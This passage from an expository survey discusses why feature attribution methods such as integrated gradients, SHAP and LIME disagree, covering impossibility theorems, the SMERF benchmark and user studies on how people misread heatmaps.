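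Agreement between methods also proves little about their faithfulness. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input both give x an attribution of zero, so a majority vote would reject integrated gradients, the only one of the three that captures x's contribution.

### A check in four steps

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement before anyone draws conclusions from it:

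1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their reference values and their ways of filling in missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps do not explain the difference.

Two explanations can conflict just because one explains a class score and the other a probability. In one of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks, for example, some features affect the class scores but not the probabilities. Methods can also disagree because they score features of different sizes. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* reports that heatmaps from Grad-CAM and integrated gradients overlapped very little (0.13 on average, where 1 is a perfect match), and treats such divergence as a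 possible safety risk. But Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid and uses no reference, while integrated gradients scores individual inputs against one, so we should expect little overlap whether or not the diagnostic model is safe.

The reference alone can cause a conflict, as it did when Koenen and Wright's x2 scored 2 from one reference and 0 from another.

Approximation error is easy to overlook, and it can make two methods appear to disagree. Sarpong and Commey use the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients should give x the full 0.993, but software estimates it by averaging the slope at a limited number of points. If it takes the slope at the end of each step, it gets 0.87 with 20 steps and 0.97 with 100. A program that calculates the Shapley value exactly would get 0.993 and appear to disagree with the 20-step estimate.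 This error can be found without a second method by checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output, as the completeness property says they should.

Two methods can pass all these steps and still give different attributions that are both correct. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do so for x1 + x1 · x2². Sarpong and Commey's general principle is stricter than their check because it also requires both methods to use the same path from the reference to the input.

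They add that a disagreement under different settings reflects the settings and not the model, but it can also reflect the model. On a linear model, gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero always agree. When they differ, as they do for Koenen and Wright's x3² (4.5 against 2.25), the model cannot be linear between zero and the input. *XALIGN* (2026) similarly treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model's behaviour, but readers can gain that insight only if they know what each method computes.

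### Eight methods as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a common definition of eight attribution methods that makes their differences easy to compare. Each one replaces the model f with a simple model g that imitates it near the input x₀:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

G is a class of simple models, here linear ones. ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood in which g should approximate f. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, either in their outputs (squared error) or in their slopes (gradient matching). The weights of g* are the attribution.

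| How the neighbourhood arises | Methods that match outputs | Methods that match slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding bell-curve noise to the input | C-LIME, a variant of LIME | SmoothGrad; the gradient, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Multiplying the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | – | Integrated gradients from zero; gradient times input, if the factor stays close to 1 |
| Setting random features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | – |

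The definition covers eight methods, but not guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement problem among the eight to their different neighbourhoods and losses.

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over all possible inputs. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches at least d. The theorem's only assumption about the loss, the class G or the original neighbourhood is that the average loss over a neighbourhood is zero exactly when f and g agree throughout it.

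For example, let f be x² for x between −1 and 2, and let G be the set of all straight lines. Every line misses x² by at least 1.125 somewhere in this range, so d = 1.125 if the loss is the absolute error. The gradient at x = 1.5 gives the line 3x − 2.25. This line is within 0.01 of x² for inputs up to 0.1 away, but at x = −1 it misses by 6.25.

The proof finds an input where g* does badly and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. Nobody may ever ask about that neighbourhood, so the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It does not show that all methods are equally good in the neighbourhood a user cares about. If f is itself in G, then d is 0 and the theorem rules out nothing. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can name the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

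Han and colleagues' advice on choosing a method is more debatable. They require an explanation of a linear model to recover the model itself. In the investment example, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 1.05 and 10, while the other five return the weights multiplied by the inputs, $105,000 and $10,000. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that add noise when the data are continuous, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion when the data are yes/no. This advice suits someone who wants to predict the model's output for other inputs, but not someone who wants to know how much each input contributed.

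### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near the input. Their results concern methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness may be defined relative to one reference input or a whole dataset. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

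With a single feature, completeness fixes the score. The table shows five made-up models at x = 2 with a reference of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| abs(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
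| x − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the input. ReLU(x − 1), abs(x − 1) and x − 1 are identical for every x above 1 but have different scores. Each score correctly measures how the output at 2 differs from the output at 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input. For any feature, any interval around its current value, any model behaviour inside that interval, and any number, there is a model that behaves that way inside the interval and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that number as its score.

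The theorem assumes that the feature can take values on both sides of the interval and that the baseline includes some of these values. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains those that follow the chosen behaviour inside the interval and continue outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

The main theorem concerns a user who looks only at the scores to tell whether a model has behaviour A, such as an output that rises with the feature, or behaviour B, such as one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with behaviour A, that the user answers A, and sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with behaviour B, that the user answers B. The two add up to at most 1, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin.

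This theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the scores of a complete and linear method in the worst case over a large class of models. A reader who knows that the model is linear can infer a great deal. The theorem does not compare methods, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so that disagreement is unavoidable.

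The result also extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a bell curve centered at 0. For a range of baselines, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these functions.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, and tested whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, which seldom matters.

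The gradient does better because it describes the model at the input itself. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can detect sensitivity to small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) at x = 1.01 is 0, although the output starts to fall once x drops by more than 0.01.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes this limit more generally. If the model could be any polynomial, we cannot infer anything about its outputs at any finite set of other inputs from its output and gradient at one input, because some polynomial matches that output and gradient and takes any chosen values at the other inputs. The gradient is informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly. For example, if the slope is 1 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit, raising x by 1 must raise the output by at least 0.75.

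When features are correlated, an explanation may change after retraining and still be faithful each time. Suppose a table lists temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and retraining sometimes produces a model that uses one column and sometimes a model that uses the other. A ranking that puts the same column first for both models must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups instead.

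### Four things people read into a heatmap

Sarpong and Commey list misreadings that have appeared in published applied papers, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. Schwenke and Atzmueller wrote similar expectations as formal rules. The table gives four common expectations, each with a method that violates it despite correctly computing the quantity the method defines.

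| What a reader assumes | Method | Case that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0 means the model does not use the input | Integrated gradients | abs(x − 1) at x = 2 with a reference of 0 |
| A brighter spot is more important | Gradient times input | Two pixels with equal weights but different brightness |
| The whole object should light up | Extremal perturbation | A network that can recognise a bird by its beak |
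| The sign shows whether the feature pushes the output up or down | Shapley value | 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2 with a reference of 0 |

The belief about zeros has affected medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the rules for who may join cancer trials, whose researchers concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of survival. But a Shapley value is an average, so a rule that helps in some combinations and harms in others can also end up near zero, as the lamp switches did.

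Suppose two pixels have the same weight in a linear model, but one has a value of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Gradient times input gives the first three times the score of the second. This correctly measures their contributions relative to black, but it does not mean that the model is more sensitive to the brighter pixel. Clark and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks when, besides adding watermarks, they made images lighter or darker. The relative importance scores rose with lightening and fell with darkening for every method except deconvolution, which showed no clear effect in two of the settings.

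If the beak is enough to preserve the network's output, extremal perturbation correctly highlights the beak and leaves the rest of the bird dark. The map accurately shows that the network needs very little of the bird, though a reader might mistake it for a poor map.

A positive Shapley value means that the feature's current value raised the output compared with the reference, not that a higher value would raise it further. In the example, x has a Shapley value of 1, but raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.9.

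### When the model does not look where people expect

In these examples the reader misunderstands a correct score, but the reader may also be wrong about the model. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises baseball bats. A viewer expects the map to highlight the bat, but the network may have learned to rely on a player and a glove. A map that highlights the player and glove would then be faithful, though it would look wrong to the viewer.

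Their benchmark, SMERF, imitates this situation with 64 × 64 pixel images. Each has a black background and up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a 10 × 10 pixel box and a 4 × 4 pixel box. The researchers chose the labels so that a network had to follow a particular rule, then found that its accuracy was at least 90% on every combination of objects and usually close to 100%.

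In two of the seven rules, one object decides the answer. For example, the answer may be "yes" whenever the large box is present, whatever the letter. The other five depend on several objects. One of them has three parts:

- If both boxes are present, the answer is "yes".
- If only the large box is present, the answer is "no".
- If the large box is absent, the letter decides.

Kim and colleagues tested 15 versions of the leading attribution methods. They measured how much of each method's credit fell on the objects that decided the answer and how much fell on other objects. They called a method successful if more than half its credit fell on the deciding objects.

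With the one-object rules, all methods except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation passed on average. Adding an irrelevant object to the image shifted credit away from the deciding object, even though the network's rule had not changed. Only one version of DeepLIFT passed for every combination of objects under both rules.

With the other five rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged only about half, and the other methods did worse. No method passed for every combination, except LRP-ε on one rule. On the three-part rule, the hardest images contained the large box and the letter B. The box decides the answer in those images, but most methods gave more credit to the letter, and none put half its credit on the box. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in every image, so a viewer could not have told which rule a network followed.

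Part of this result comes from the scoring. Under the three-part rule, an image with only a B is a "yes", and adding the large box turns it into a "no". The letter would have decided the answer without the box, so a Shapley value measured from a blank image should give it some credit. If the network's output is 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for a blank image, the Shapley values are 0.25 for the letter and −0.75 for the box. The training data contained no blank images for this rule, so the network's output for one could be anything. Exact Shapley values would still put more than half the credit on the box unless that output were 0, so the scoring probably does not explain the whole failure.

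The black background also favours methods that multiply by the input, since they always give black pixels a score of zero. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far below half on its worst combination of objects, even with the one-object rules.

### What people do with explanations

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested people directly, using images in which the importance of each feature could be measured. The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which each have eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape vary with the type of animal. They trained a network to 96.7% accuracy, then changed one attribute at a time to see how often the network's answer flipped. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7%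 of answers, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%.

Online participants saw one of three kinds of explanation and said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the output. The third saw "concepts", which are sets of images with highlighted regions that corresponded to patterns inside the network.

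| Explanation | Participants | Correct, all attributes | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Participants who saw the highlighted regions did worse than random guessing. In their written answers, 38 participants across the study said or implied that a relevant feature should light up completely and consistently. One saw the whole animal highlighted and concluded that the legs did not matter, because otherwise only the legs and the neighbouring blocks would have lit up. Others could not tell whether the highlighting on an animal referred to its colour, shape or rotation, since all of these occupy the same pixels.

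The study did not test heatmaps from attribution methods, but heatmaps also mark regions, so they should cause the same confusion. Some of the participants' "errors" are debatable. Changing the animal's posture flipped about 3.5% of answers, nearly as many as changing the shape, but the researchers counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because posture did not consistently push answers in one direction.

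*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment in which attribution methods helped people in some scenarios, but none helped them understand a model's failures. The attribution maps were as faithful in that scenario as in those where they helped. The paper suggests the maps failed to help because they show which regions influence a model's output but not which features the model detects there, so they are of little use when the important regions look alike in different classes.

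People also react less to conflicting explanations than researchers might expect. In *When Explanations Differ*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2025) used scenarios to interview 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care. Conflicts between explanations were not the clinicians' main concern, as long as the prediction was accurate and the explanation was useful and matched their own reasoning. The published version, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, adds that conflicts could prompt useful scepticism, and that the clinicians prioritised their own assessment of the patient.

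This attitude is sensible for a doctor who can examine the patient, but it makes an explanation unlikely to change a mistaken view. Clinicians who trust the explanations that match their own views are judging plausibility. They would accept an unfaithful explanation that agrees with them and might reject a faithful one that reveals a strange shortcut in the model. The clinicians were discussing scenarios in the interviews, so their answers do not show whether a conflict would change their decisions with real patients.

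### Changing the methods or informing the users

Some researchers conclude that attribution methods should do what people expect. Schwenke and Atzmueller test them on that basis, and Kim and colleagues warn that methods highlighting the wrong objects are likely to mislead practitioners, who use heatmaps because they do not know the model's rule. Few readers will look up how a score is defined, so a heatmap that can't be understood without the definition will keep misleading them.

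These expectations conflict. When both lamp switches are up, complete scores compared with both down must add up to 0. The switches play identical roles, so fair scores must also be equal, which makes both 0. No method can therefore be complete, treat identical roles equally and reserve 0 for unused inputs. Occlusion meets the expectation about zeros here, but its scores are not complete.

Sarpong and Commey would instead tell users what the scores measure. Under their checklist, researchers would state the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the reference, how missing features are filled in, the approximation error and the method's known weaknesses. For integrated gradients with a black reference, they could note in one line under the heatmap that the method compares the picture with a black one and that black areas always score 0.

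But giving users more information may not be enough. Sixt and colleagues required participants to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests, and those shown concept-based explanations still did worse than chance. Even the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues questioned often had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) points out that separate research communities study faults in the methods and problems on the users' side, although the two can occur together. A heatmap may look strange because the method is faulty, the model behaves unexpectedly and the user's expectation is mistaken, and a caption addresses only the mistaken expectation.

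Bilodeau and colleagues suggest starting from the user's question and answering it directly. A loan applicant who asks whether more savings would help does not need a savings score, because the bank can run the model again with a higher savings amount.

They also calculate how many runs such an approach needs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output can never change more than L times as much as the input. A test that runs the model on n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

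1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. Testing ten pixels together at the same settings takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can examine every combination of pixels in a photograph this way.
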